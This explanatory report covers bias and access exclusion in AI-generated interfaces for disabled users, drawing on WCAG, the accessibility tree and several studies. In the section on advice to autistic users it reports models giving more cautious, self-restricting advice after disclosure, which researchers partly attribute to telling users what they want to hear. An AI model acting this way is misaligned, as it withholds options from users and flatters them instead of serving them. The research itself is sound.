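# Bias and exclusion in AI-generated interfaces for disabled users, and the safeguards against them

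## What are generative interfaces, and how can they fail disabled users?

A generative interface is a user interface for which a generative AI model produces some or all of the text, images, layout or code, either before release or during use. Most now come from large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text or code by predicting what comes next. Because web pages are made of code, these models can also write the buttons, forms and menus people use to book trains or read exam results. Many disabled people use those pages through assistive technology, which is software or equipment, such as a switch or a magnifier, that they use to operate a device. A generated interface can fail disabled users because its content is wrong or demeaning, or because they cannot operate it.

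Researchers define generative interfaces differently. Ryskeldiev (2026), in *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge*, limits the term to interfaces that models produce while someone is using them. *Software as Content* (2026) stresses that the model makes the whole interactive surface as well as the content on it, and summarises a definition by Lee that puts more weight on people and machines designing together beforehand. A broad definition, covering interfaces generated before or during use, is more useful for accessibility because a button without a label blocks a blind person in either case.

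### Three cases

Chatbots are the most familiar example. In October 2026, OpenAI began bringing its GPT-6 model to all ChatGPT users, including those with free accounts, with a feature called Intelligent UI. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that an answer can now mix text with graphics, buttons, forms and charts. The model can also build a calculator or a game. *Google's Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (Southern, 2026) reports that AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google Search, can also build interactive tools.

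A web page from a coding agent is harder to recognise as generated. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits software files at a person's request. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes such agents as able to create nearly any interface from a prompt. If a hairdresser asks an agent for a booking page and puts it online, every customer gets the same page, and few will know that a model wrote it.

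In the remaining case, software rebuilds a screen for one user while they are using it. Ryskeldiev, who works at the research arm of the Japanese marketplace company Mercari, describes a browser extension that uses an LLM to adapt cluttered shopping pages for screen reader users. In one mode, the LLM writes a new text-only page with headings in a sensible reading order. In the other, it keeps the page's appearance and changes only the underlying structure and labels.

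Failures are easier to prevent when an interface is generated before people use it. Somebody could test the hairdresser's page with a keyboard before it goes live, but nobody can do that with a calculator generated in the middle of a chat or a shop page rebuilt on the spot. *GUIDE* (2026), which presents a tool for designers of such systems, says the basic difficulty is that designers can neither directly specify nor see every interface the system may produce.

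### From a prompt to a spoken word

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to turn a request, such as "make me something to split a restaurant bill between friends", into a working screen. An LLM first writes a specification of the goal, features and components the screen needs. It then writes a more formal plan with two levels. The upper level is a graph whose nodes are the views of the interface and whose edges are the moves between them, for instance from a list of diners to a summary of who owes what. The lower level describes each component as a finite state machine, $M = (S, E, \delta, s_0)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $E$ is the set of user events such as clicks, $\delta$ is a function that gives the next state for each state and event, and $s_0$ is the starting state. For example, a panel for adding a diner would have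 the states "closed" and "open", start closed, and open on a click.

The LLM writes the page code from the plan, the request and ready-made components. The system generates several candidates and scores each from 0 to 100 against a rubric that an LLM wrote for that request. It then generates new candidates from the best one, repeating until a candidate reaches 90 or five rounds have passed. For a request about quantum physics, the rubric included visual structure, clarity and how well the page explained the concept. Accessibility affects the result of such a process only if the LLM happens to include it in the rubric or the developers require it.

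Other systems give the model less direct control over the code. *Software as Content* describes one called Jelly, in which the LLM writes a structured description of the data and their relations, and fixed rules turn that description into a screen. An accessibility fault in one of those rules would recur wherever the rule applied, but fixing the rule would correct the fault in all those places.

A browser uses the code it receives to draw the page and to build a parallel structure called the accessibility tree, which holds the role and state of each element (for example, a menu item that is currently enabled). Assistive technology works from this tree. A screen reader, which turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille, therefore depends on what the code has put into the tree, not on the picture a sighted user sees.

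The most important entry for a button is its accessible name, the label by which assistive technology identifies a button, field or image. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, sets out how browsers must determine this name in *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026). In simplified terms, the browser checks these sources in order: text elsewhere on the page that the code points to as the label, a label in the element's own code, built-in equivalents such as an image's alternative text, text inside the element, and a tooltip. If all of these are empty, the element has no name. The name can differ from what is on the screen, because it can include text that a designer has made fully transparent and it leaves out visible icons that have no text equivalent.

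Suppose the bill splitter has a plus sign button for adding a diner. The model might have written that button in any of the four ways below, which all look identical with the right styling.

| Code | What a screen reader typically announces |
|---|---|
| `<button aria-label="Add a person">[icon]</button>` | "Add a person, button" |
| `<button>[icon]</button>` | "button" |
| `<button aria-label="Delete">[icon]</button>` | "Delete, button" |
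| `<div onclick="addPerson()">[icon]</div>` | nothing useful, and the Tab key skips it |

Besides the name, the code must record whether the panel is open, in a form that the browser can pass on to a screen reader. Otherwise, a sighted user sees the panel open, but a screen reader user does not learn of the change. Chen and colleagues' state machine already includes "open" as a state, but the model still has to write that state into the page in the right form.

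### What a program can check, and what takes a person

Developers and auditors check web pages for faults like these against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard. The current version, WCAG 2.2, dates from October 2023. According to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*, it has 13 guidelines under four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Each guideline has success criteria, which are single testable requirements at three levels, A, AA and AAA. A page conforms by meeting the criteria for its level, and many legal duties refer to these criteria. WCAG also applies to pages written by a model, since W3C lists "AI web interfaces" among the things the standard covers.

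The relevant criterion for the bill splitter is 4.1.2, which is at level A, the most basic level. W3C's *Understanding SC 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (Level A)* explains that software must be able to determine the name and role of every component, and that assistive technology must be able to detect changes to a component's state. The criterion expressly covers components that scripts generate.

A program can test part of this. The second button in the table fails W3C's published test rule *Button has non-empty accessible name*, which means the page does not meet 4.1.2. When a page passes the rule, W3C says only that the criterion "needs further testing". The button called "Delete" passes, for example, because its name is not empty. The rule doesn't test the fake button made from a `div`, the worst of the four versions, because it applies only to elements that have the role of a button and this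 one has no role. Other checks may catch it.

Errors of meaning need a different kind of test. W3C's *Image accessible name is descriptive* gives the example of a W3C logo whose alternative text, "ERCIM logo", names another organisation. Geiger similarly writes in *Automated accessibility testing*, a guide from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, that programs are good at checking numeric thresholds, such as the contrast between text and background, and at spotting missing labels. They struggle to judge whether alternative text is useful, whether the reading order is logical, or whether an error message gives the user anything to act on.

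Geiger adds that AI-assisted tools show promise on some of these questions, though they still work by inference. That seems right, and tools will be able to check more over time. A model that can read images could well catch the wrong logo, for example. It is harder for any tool to determine why a picture is on the page and what a particular reader needs from it. W3C's *Selecting Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools* states that tools cannot determine accessibility and can only assist people in doing so.

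Even full conformance with accessibility guidelines does not guarantee a usable page. The draft of W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2020) acknowledged that following the guidelines would not meet every need of the disabled people they cover. In September, W3C (2026) published a working draft of a successor, WCAG 3.0, which still needs several years of work. Under this draft, organisations could formally assert, for example, that they have tested their captions with people who need them and fixed the problems those people found. Such assertions describe an organisation's process, which a scan of the finished page cannot reveal.

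### Biased content and blocked access

Access exclusion is output that a disabled person cannot perceive, operate or understand. WCAG barely covers whether a sentence is insulting, so output that stereotypes, demeans, misinforms or underserves disabled people needs a separate term, content bias.

Inaccessible design and biased content are separate problems in a generated interface. Suppose Ana, who uses a wheelchair and works her computer by keyboard because a mouse hurts her hands, asks a chatbot to plan a weekend in Lisbon with live music. She mentions the wheelchair. The chatbot might build a page that works flawlessly from the keyboard, with every button labelled, but ignore the music and suggest a quiet hotel, a short drive past the sights and bringing a carer. That page is accessible, but its content is biased. The chatbot might instead produce an excellent plan, with step-free routes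 and two good concert venues, on a page she can't use because choosing between the evenings requires dragging cards with a mouse.

An accessibility checker would miss the problem with the first page, and a reviewer who read only the words would miss the problem with the second. A safeguard that works on one failure may therefore have no effect on the other, and evidence about one should not count as evidence about both.

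Bias and exclusion can also occur together in a single line of code. When a model writes the alternative text for a photograph, a blind reader relies on that text to know what the photograph shows. If the model describes a man at his desk as "confined to a wheelchair" and leaves out what he is doing, the reader gets a stereotype instead of the information in the picture.

Much of this stems from what is usually called ableism, which means beliefs or practices that treat disabled people as lesser, or non-disabled bodies and minds as the norm. The hotel and carer examples are easy to recognise as ableist. The mouse-only cards are ableist too, because they treat being able to drag with a mouse as the norm, even if nobody involved holds any view about disabled people.

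### Where the problem lies

Disabled people are hard to treat as a single group. W3C's draft of WCAG 3.0 covers disabilities that affect sight, hearing, movement, speech, thinking or learning, as well as sensory disorders, and it includes people who have several of these at once. A standard remedy can fail someone with more than one disability. Captions help a deaf person who can see them, but someone who is both deaf and blind may need the same words in braille. Needs can also conflict, since strong contrast that helps one reader can give another a headache. Many disabilities are invisible to others, and many change over years or within a day. *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (Jahangir and Ishii, 2026) represents a person with four numbers, for vision, movement, cognition and hearing, each from 0 to 1, where 1 means full functional ability. This profile makes the problem tractable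 for a computer, but it leaves out speech, pain and fatigue. A fixed profile also cannot show that someone types well only until about noon.

People also disagree about what a disability is. In the medical view, the problem lies in the person. Ana has a condition of the hands, and the remedy is to treat it or give her a device that compensates. In the social view, which British disability activists developed in the 1970s, the problem lies in the surroundings. Ana has an impairment, but a designer's decision to require dragging disables her on the travel page. The social view appeals to people who build interfaces because the design is the part they can change. Its critics answer that some of what disabled people live with, such as pain or exhaustion, would remain in a perfectly designed world. That is a fair objection to the social view as a complete theory of disability, but it hardly justifies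 making Ana drag cards.

Much of the work on adaptive interfaces starts from a related idea, ability-based design, in which the system adapts to what a person can do. Both Ryskeldiev and Jahangir and Ishii trace the idea to the researcher Jacob Wobbrock and his colleagues. Whether a generative interface takes this approach shows in the data it holds about its user. If the data says that Ana "has a motor impairment", the model has to guess what she needs, but if it says that she "needs every action to work from the keyboard", somebody can check whether the page meets that need.

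Designers of generated interfaces cannot inspect every screen, so Ryskeldiev argues that their work shifts from drawing layouts to setting policies on what the model must preserve, what it may rearrange, and what happens when generation fails. Designers can write these policies as output constraints (explicit rules for what a model produces) or prompt templates (fixed instructions with slots for each user and task), and disabled people can help write them. This leaves open which of these safeguards exist and whether they reduce harm to people. Designers can say what a safeguard is meant to do, and automated checkers can count the faults that remain in the code, but only Ana and other disabled users can supply evidence of whether she gets to her concert.

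## How do a model's answers change when it learns that the user is disabled?

The chatbot that recommended a quiet hotel to Ana is fictional, but researchers have measured similar shifts in real models. They usually ask a model the same question twice, once mentioning a disability and once not, and compare the answers. Telling a system that the user has a disability, either directly or through a stored profile, is called disclosure. In these tests, disclosing autism made models more cautious, and questions about disability often got worse answers than other questions. It is harder to say how much of the change is bias, because people usually disclose a disability to get a different answer.

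### Advice to autistic users

The most careful of these tests concerns autism. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) examined everyday advice because autistic people already ask chatbots about work and relationships, and some mention their autism hoping for more relevant answers.

The researchers started with 12 stereotypes documented in earlier work: that autistic people have poor social skills, or are introverted, difficult, dangerous, very intelligent or very unintelligent, weird, obsessive, uninterested in romance, unemotional, creative, honest or mean. For each stereotype, they wrote a dilemma in the form "Should I do A or B?". In the one for introversion, for example, the user is tired after work and colleagues have invited them for drinks. Six LLMs then each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, giving 120 scenarios per stereotype. The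 models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.

The same six models then gave the advice. Each model answered each scenario ten times under each of four conditions, in which the user said they were autistic, said nothing about autism, claimed the stereotyped trait (such as being introverted), or claimed the opposite trait. Each time, the model had to pick A or B and give a reason. This produced 1,200 answers per condition for each stereotype and model, about 345,000 in total.

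The two trait conditions make this study stronger than a simple comparison with and without disclosure. If a model more often advises autistic users to skip the drinks, the cause may be a stereotype that autistic people are introverted, or it may be something else. Wohn and colleagues therefore first tested whether introversion affects the advice, by comparing self-described introverts with extroverts. They did the same for every stereotype, and the trait changed the advice by more than chance would explain in 64 of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model. They then compared autistic users with users who had disclosed nothing, and found a significant shift in 36 of the 72. Finally, they checked whether the trait and the autism disclosure changed the advice most in the same scenarios.

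They measured the size of a shift as

$$\Delta = \frac{|P_1 - P_2|}{\max(P_1, P_2)}$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the shares of answers that recommend a given option under the two conditions. A gap of 0 means the model recommended the option equally often in both, and a gap of 0.5 means it did so half as often in one as in the other.

When asked about an invitation to drinks, Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining in 186 of 1,200 answers (15.5%) without disclosure and in 892 (74%) when the user disclosed autism. The disclosure gap is (892 − 186) / 892 = 0.79. The model gave the same advice 675 times (56%) to users who called themselves introverted, shy or the like, and 62 times to self-described extroverts, which gives a trait gap of 0.91. Introversion therefore affects this model's advice, and disclosing autism shifts the advice further in the same direction than introversion does. The low count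 for extroverts also helps to rule out a simpler explanation, that the model becomes cautious whenever users describe themselves.

The table below shows the share of answers that recommended the more cautious option, first without disclosure and then with it. It covers the four stereotypes on which at least five of the six models shifted significantly. The percentages come from Wohn and colleagues' published counts.

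| Model | Decline an invitation | Stick with a favourite | Stay home instead of dating | Avoid a confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% → 74% | 64% → 95% | 29% → 33% | 39% → 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% → 77% | 59% → 94% | 29% → 46% | 45% → 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16% → 74% | 62% → 93% | 39% → 57% | 35% → 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% → 84% | 24% → 79% | 49% → 69% | 32% → 36% |
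| Qwen3-235B | 44% → 75% | 23% → 60% | 33% → 40% | 34% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% → 61% | 20% → 73% | 24% → 30% | 33% → 43% |

On average, disclosure made a model about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining an invitation. The gaps for sticking with a favourite, such as a film the user has seen ten times, ranged from 0.33 to 0.73. For dating, the largest gap was 0.40 (Llama), and for confrontation it was 0.20 (Claude). Disclosure made little difference in the dilemmas about low intelligence, honesty and meanness, where the gaps were 0.06 or less. Claude had the largest average gap across all 12 stereotypes (0.25), and Gemini had the smallest (0.10).

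The stereotype explanation fits some of these shifts better than others. In Gemini's advice on sticking with a favourite, obsessiveness tended to have the most effect in the same scenarios as autism (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match). Claude's advice on invitations shows a similar match between introversion and autism (0.55). But the average correlation across all stereotypes was close to zero for Llama and Qwen, and only 0.33 for DeepSeek, the highest of the six models.

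The evidence for stereotyping is weakest in the answers about confrontation. Wohn and colleagues list "dangerous" among the stereotypes that most models applied to autistic users. DeepSeek recommended confronting someone in 69% of answers to users who called themselves dangerous or something similar, and in 62% of answers to users who called themselves calm. If it were applying the stereotype, disclosing autism should have raised the figure, but the figure fell from 67% to 57%. General caution towards autistic people explains the drop better than a stereotype of them as dangerous. The researchers suggest that the models' risk aversion and tendency to tell users what they presumably want to hear account for part of the pattern.

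The set-up also differs from a real conversation. The researchers and the models wrote the dilemmas, so none came from an autistic person with a decision to make. The models had to choose A or B, so they couldn't suggest a compromise, such as going for one drink and leaving early.

### What autistic people thought of the advice

The counts don't measure whether the cautious advice is bad for anyone, so Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65. The interviewer is also autistic and told the participants so. Each participant looked at three charts of how disclosure had changed the models' recommendations and three pairs of full answers, each pair with one answer written with disclosure and one without.

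Participants disagreed about the caution. One welcomed it because she did not want a chatbot to push her into something that would lead to burnout. Another was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and said such advice could do real damage. A third thought the advice made some sense in that scenario. A man in his thirties described the general pattern as safe but self-restricting, saying, "It's not helping you be you." Some participants found the advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

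Participants agreed more about style. Several liked that the answers to autistic users were more specific and suggested concrete actions, and some found the ordinary answers wordy and vague. But the answers to autistic users could also sound clinical, and the question in the paper's title is one participant's reaction to a particularly cold one.

Some participants who saw only the charts assumed that the models' reasoning was condescending. They judged the recommendations more kindly after reading the models' explanations, which might mention the autistic person's comfort. Their first impression may have been unfair, but the change is worrying because a model can write a considerate reason for almost any recommendation. A user at home sees the explanation without the chart, so someone who reads a kind explanation of why they might prefer to stay in cannot know that the model gives most autistic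 users the same advice.

Most participants, including some of the harshest critics, would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people. One planned to tell ChatGPT as soon as the interview was over, and only one said he would not disclose it. The interviews show that the same cautious answer can help one autistic person and insult another, but they cannot show how common each view is, because there were only 11 participants and the researchers had picked the examples to reflect their results.

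### Other disabilities

Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) ran a broader study, *AccessEval*, covering nine groups of disabilities and 21 models. They used GPT-4o and manual checks to prepare 234 neutral questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. They then paired each question with nine versions that mention a disability, making 2,106 such versions in total. For example, a question about how parents can support children's education at home is paired with the same question about children with vision impairments.

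They scored every answer in three ways. A word-list program called VADER rated its tone, and a classifier called Regard rated how favourably it presented people. Another LLM, Qwen2.5-72B, graded its relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity from 1 to 10. These grades agreed well with those of human raters (a rank correlation of 0.84). For each measure $M$, the result is the share of pairs in which the disability question (DQ) scored at least 5% below its neutral partner (NQ):

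$$\Delta_M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(M_{\text{NQ},i} - M_{\text{DQ},i} \geq 0.05 \times M_{\text{NQ},i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Depending on the model, the answer to the disability question got a lower quality grade in 23% to 57% of pairs, with 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49% for GPT-4o. Tone was worse in 50% to 62% of pairs, and social perception was worse in 47% to 61%.

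These percentages show how often a score fell, even by one point on the ten-point scale. They do not show how far scores fell or how often the answer to the disability question scored higher. Even if the two kinds of answer were equally good, random variation could lower the score in close to half the pairs on a finely graded measure such as tone. The figures for tone and social perception are therefore weak evidence on their own. An answer may also score lower on a word-list measure simply because it repeats a word like "disorder".

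The evidence on quality is better. Panda and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B's average scores on questions about vision and found a systematic difference, which was clearest in the quality grades. In their examples, models also made obvious mistakes, such as suggesting wheelchair access for blind people and screen readers for deaf people. One recommended a non-existent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. However, the disability questions often require specialist knowledge that the neutral ones do not, and in many of them the person asking is a parent or a professional. The test therefore measures how well models answer questions about disability more than how they react when a user discloses one.

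Models also leave out some disabilities when a question doesn't name one. In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces can become more accessible, and counted how many of the same nine disability groups each answer covered. Average coverage ranged from 44% of the groups for a small Qwen model to 64% for GPT-4.1. The table shows the quality results from Panda and colleagues alongside GPT-4.1's coverage.

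| Disability | Pairs in which the disability question got a lower quality grade (Panda and colleagues, all models) | General answers that covered the disability (Dash and colleagues, GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 48% | 26% |
| Neurological | 43% | 66% |
| Hearing | 42% | 80% |
| Mobility | 42% | 89% |
| Genetic and developmental | 41% | 40% |
| Learning | 37% | 69% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 37% | 51% |
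| Vision | 37% | 91% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 36% | 63% |

Speech impairments had the worst results in both columns. On the other measures, answers about hearing were the most likely to have a worse tone (67% of pairs), and answers about mobility were the most likely to present people less favourably (63%). Detail varied even more between disabilities than coverage did. GPT-4.1 gave several concrete details about vision in 34% of its answers, about speech in 3%, and about genetic and developmental disorders in none.

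Dash and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed all nine groups and told the model to cover each one where relevant. Four smaller models' coverage rose by only three to five percentage points, to between 56% and 61%. Answers were capped at a few hundred words, which may have left too little room for nine groups. Another caveat is that GPT-4.1, which scored highest, also drafted the questions and graded the answers, although a second model's grades agreed reasonably well with its own.

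In *Who's Asking?*, Hari, Panda and colleagues (2025) gave eight models the questions from *AccessEval* and told them to guess each writer's gender, income, education and cultural background, and whether the writer lived in a city. The questions usually didn't contain enough information to tell, but the models still made a definite guess for 59% of the neutral questions on average, and Qwen2.5-72B did so for 97% of the questions that mentioned a disability.

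Mentioning a disability hardly changed how often most models guessed, but it changed some of the guesses. Qwen2.5 3B assigned a low income in fewer than 5% of its guesses on neutral questions, compared with 18% when the question mentioned a speech impairment and 20% when it mentioned a genetic or developmental disorder. Llama 3.2 3B chose low income in 93% of its guesses when the question mentioned mobility. Guesses about gender shifted towards women for sensory and cognitive disorders and towards men for learning disorders.

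Hari and colleagues instructed the models to guess, so their results do not show that an assistant makes such guesses without being asked. An assistant that did might show Ana only the cheapest hotels because she had mentioned a wheelchair.

These three studies are not independent, because they share the same disability categories and at least one researcher, Srikant Panda. Like Wohn and colleagues, they tested older models, many of which companies have since replaced, and none of the four studies covers GPT-6. Newer models may well confuse deaf and blind users less often, since Panda and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more accurate. However, they found no improvement with size in tone or social perception. Better-informed models will not necessarily be less overcautious either, because excessive caution is not a gap in knowledge.

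*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) describes a more recent test, which looks for answers that treat disabled adults like children. It puts 500 questions to five models that anyone can download, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, and compares answers without disclosure to answers under 26 forms of disclosure, for a total of 65,000 pairs. In some forms, the user mentions the disability just before the question. In others, the user mentions it earlier in the conversation, which is closer to how people use assistants and lets the researchers see whether it still affects the answer to a later question.

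### What assistants remember

Many assistants now also carry facts from one conversation into later ones. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Tazike and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and what happens to that information afterwards. It uses contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. For example, a doctor who tells an employer about a patient's diagnosis violates the patient's privacy, even though it was fine for the patient to tell the doctor.

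When asked what they had told an assistant, six of the 12 participants began with an instruction instead of a diagnosis. One blind participant would mention using a screen reader or ask for answers without stray asterisks. Another had mentioned a wheelchair to get suggestions for accessible outings, but had never named their condition. Participants named a diagnosis mainly when asking medical questions, or as shorthand for a long list of limits they expected the model to know already.

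Naming a condition did not always lead an assistant to account for the limits it causes. One participant with spinal muscular atrophy, who cannot stand, had named the condition and was still warned not to stand up too quickly. Another told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy and mentioned feeling unwell, and it suggested taking a walk. Five participants described an assistant ignoring a physical limit they had stated. Disclosure had too little effect on the advice in these cases, whereas Wohn and colleagues measured it having too much.

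Seven participants welcomed the assistants' memory because it spared them from explaining themselves repeatedly, which makes it an accessibility feature for someone who types slowly. But assistants also used stored facts where they did not apply. One user had mentioned that carers prepare things for them in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the carers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no carer was there. The same user had also set up a separate diet adviser, and then found its rules applied to a dinner with a friend. Another assistant attributed a client's details to the user who had asked on the client's behalf.

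Users may not know what an assistant has stored about them. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked. The entries included health information for 35% of the users. A system can also infer an unstated disability. One blind participant, who makes media about blindness, believed that ChatGPT had inferred their blindness from material they uploaded.

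Whether people felt safe disclosing a disability depended largely on whom they thought they were telling. Six participants thought mainly of the assistant, and found it easier to confide in than people because it would not judge them. Three thought mainly of the company behind it, and disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted. One participant had described their disabilities openly to an assistant, was later quickly rejected for an internship at the company that makes it, and wondered whether someone there had read the conversations. There is no evidence that anyone did, but the applicant had no way to check.

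In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, about 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if a technology company received the images.

Eight participants discussed adding a button to each message to tell the assistant whether to remember it, and four rejected the idea. One explained that nobody can say in advance when a fact will matter. All five who discussed a visible record of what the assistant had stored liked the idea, and others wanted limits on who could see the information or how long it was kept. The twelve participants were mostly experienced with technology and do not represent all disabled users, and they could only report the reuse of their information that they had noticed. But their accounts come from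 ordinary use of commercial products, which the tests with invented questions do not cover.

### When is a different answer justified?

An adaptive interface needs some information about a user's disability. Ana's travel page can offer keyboard controls and step-free routes only if the system is told that she needs them, but that information may also lead it to suggest the quiet hotel and the carer. Hiding her disability would prevent both the stereotyped suggestions and the useful adaptations. The problem is worse when a system adds a stored profile to every prompt, because this discloses the disability even for tasks where it is irrelevant.

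A model that gives advice should not aim to answer identically whether or not a user discloses a disability. Wohn and colleagues point out that ignoring the disclosure entirely would be strange or even dismissive, though the same change in advice can be welcome personalisation for one user and bias for another. Identical answers may be a reasonable standard for a program that ranks job applications, where mentioning a disability should not lower someone's place.

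One way to separate the two is to state the need instead of the disability and compare the answers. The system could plan Ana's weekend three times: once with "I use a wheelchair", once with "I need step-free routes and venues", and once with neither. If step-free routes appear in both of the first two plans, the need explains them. If the music disappears only when she mentions the wheelchair, the model has assumed something about wheelchair users that she never said. Participants in both interview studies had similarly described relevant traits or needs instead of giving a diagnosis.

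The comparison does not settle every case, because a label can carry true information that the user has not spelled out. If Ana names a condition that often causes fatigue, suggesting somewhere to rest between concerts, such as a café with seats near the venue, could be useful even though she did not ask. If she doesn't need the rest, she can ignore the suggestion. But if the model wrongly assumes she will be tired and leaves out the late concert, she loses an option without knowing it existed.

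Users must also be able to overrule the guess, since the interviews show that no single level of caution suits all autistic people. Wohn and colleagues propose that personalisation based on disclosure should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and unburdensome. The last two conflict, because a more specific profile takes more work to write and update. Wohn and colleagues also suggest a setting that lets users choose between more protective and more adventurous advice, though someone asking for help may not know which they need.

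One of their participants suggested a simpler approach, which was to ask the same question with and without disclosing the disability and compare the answers. An interface could do this itself and show what the disclosure had changed. Ana would then see that the plan made without mention of her wheelchair included two concerts, and could ask for them back.

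## How can a generated interface shut a disabled user out?

Even if the chatbot gave Ana both her concerts back, it could still put them on a page she can't use. Many of the faults that make a page unusable, such as pale text and unlabelled fields, are old ones that models pick up from existing websites. Generated interfaces also add newer faults, such as a screen that changes between visits.

### Faults copied from other websites

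WebAIM (2025), a non-profit accessibility group at Utah State University, scanned the home pages of a million popular websites and found that 34% of form fields lacked a proper label and 18.5% of images had no alternative text. An LLM trained on sites like these will sometimes leave out labels and alternative text too, because it writes what usually comes next. A blind person may then not be able to tell whether a field is for a name or a card number.

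Gullo (2026) argues, roughly, in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It* that a model trained on an inaccessible web will produce more inaccessible pages. Training probably does explain the models' habits, but models can also write a proper label when someone asks for one. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites, all of which had accessibility faults. The agents spent about half their steps checking their work, but none ran an accessibility check, even though accessibility came up in the model's reasoning in nearly half of the runs where the researchers could read it. The models evidently had some of the relevant knowledge. The faults remained because nobody checked for them, and a person who builds a site by describing it may not know to check.

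### Did AI make the web less accessible in 2026?

WebAIM repeats its scan every February, and the results got worse in 2026. In the table below, the 2024 and 2025 figures come from WebAIM (2024) and WebAIM (2025). The 2026 error count comes from a later WebAIM article, the 2026 page size from Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, and the other 2026 figures from News Wire's *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build* (2026).

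| Home pages of the top million websites | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with a detected WCAG failure | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Detected errors per page | 56.8 | 51.0 | 56.1 |
| Elements per page | 1,173 | 1,257 | 1,437 |
| Errors per 100 elements | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Pages with low-contrast text | 81.0% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Pages with images lacking alternative text | 54.5% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
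| Pages with unlabelled form fields | 48.6% | 48.2% | 51.0% |
| Pages with empty links | 44.6% | 45.4% | 46.3% |

In 2026, the share of pages with a detected failure rose for the first time since 2020, returning to its 2024 level. That was still below the 98.1% recorded in 2020, so Gullo exaggerates in writing that the rise wiped out six years of progress.

WebAIM, quoted by News Wire, says the trends "likely reflect" greater reliance on ready-made third-party code and on automated or AI-assisted coding. That is a reasonable guess, but the scan can't confirm it, because it examines finished pages and can't detect whether a person or a model wrote them. The error count also varies from year to year. It rose by 13.6% in 2024, which WebAIM thought might partly reflect a changed sample and more thorough tests, then fell by 10.3% in 2025, when many developers were already using AI.

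The average home page also had about 14% more elements in 2026 than in 2025 but only 10% more errors, so errors per element fell slightly. WebAIM warns against relying on that ratio, since a page can gain hundreds of harmless elements along with a dozen new barriers. AI may be one reason pages are growing.

A better test would compare pages that models and people wrote for the same purpose. *Human or LLM* (2025) took ten real web projects and had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder rewrite the main files behind their interfaces. Huq and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that model-written code is slightly more accessible than people's code, though still poor. If that holds for current models, AI could make the web less accessible only in some other way, such as by helping people publish more pages than they test. News Wire reports some support for this from a survey of 2,530 digital professionals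 by Level Access, which sells accessibility testing. Among those who used AI, 51% said it had sped up development, but only 30% said it had sped up testing.

### Pale text across a whole site

Low-contrast text was the most common fault in WebAIM's scans, and Huq and colleagues found it on every website their agents built. It mainly affects people with low vision, who may see a grey smudge where the price should be. WCAG measures contrast as

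$$C = \frac{L_1 + 0.05}{L_2 + 0.05}$$

where $L_1$ is the relative luminance (roughly, the brightness) of the lighter colour and $L_2$ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black text on white scores 21. Ordinary text needs at least 4.5 to meet level AA, and large text needs 3.

A website often defines each colour once, under a name that the rest of the code refers to. If a model writes `--muted-text: #999999`, a mid-grey with a contrast of only 2.8 against white, and uses it for dates, prices and the labels on minor buttons, that text will be hard to read on every page. Huq and colleagues found the same faint text in the recipe cards, weekly plan and shopping list of their meal-planning sites, and suspected that a shared colour setting was the cause.

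Changing the value to `#767676` raises the contrast to 4.5 and fixes every place that uses the name. Wherever the model wrote the grey in directly instead, somebody has to find and change each copy.

### Controls with missing or misleading names

A form field without an accessible name causes more trouble than a button without one, because the user has to know what to type. The two fields below can look identical on the screen.

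| | Faulty | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `<span>Card number</span> <input type="text">` | `<label for="card">Card number</label> <input id="card" type="text">` |
| What a screen reader typically announces at the field | "edit, blank" | "Card number, edit, blank" |

In the faulty version, the words sit next to the field, but nothing in the code connects them. A blind person who tabs to the field hears only that they can type there. They may go back and work out which words belong to which field, but on a form with ten such fields they will probably make a mistake or give up.

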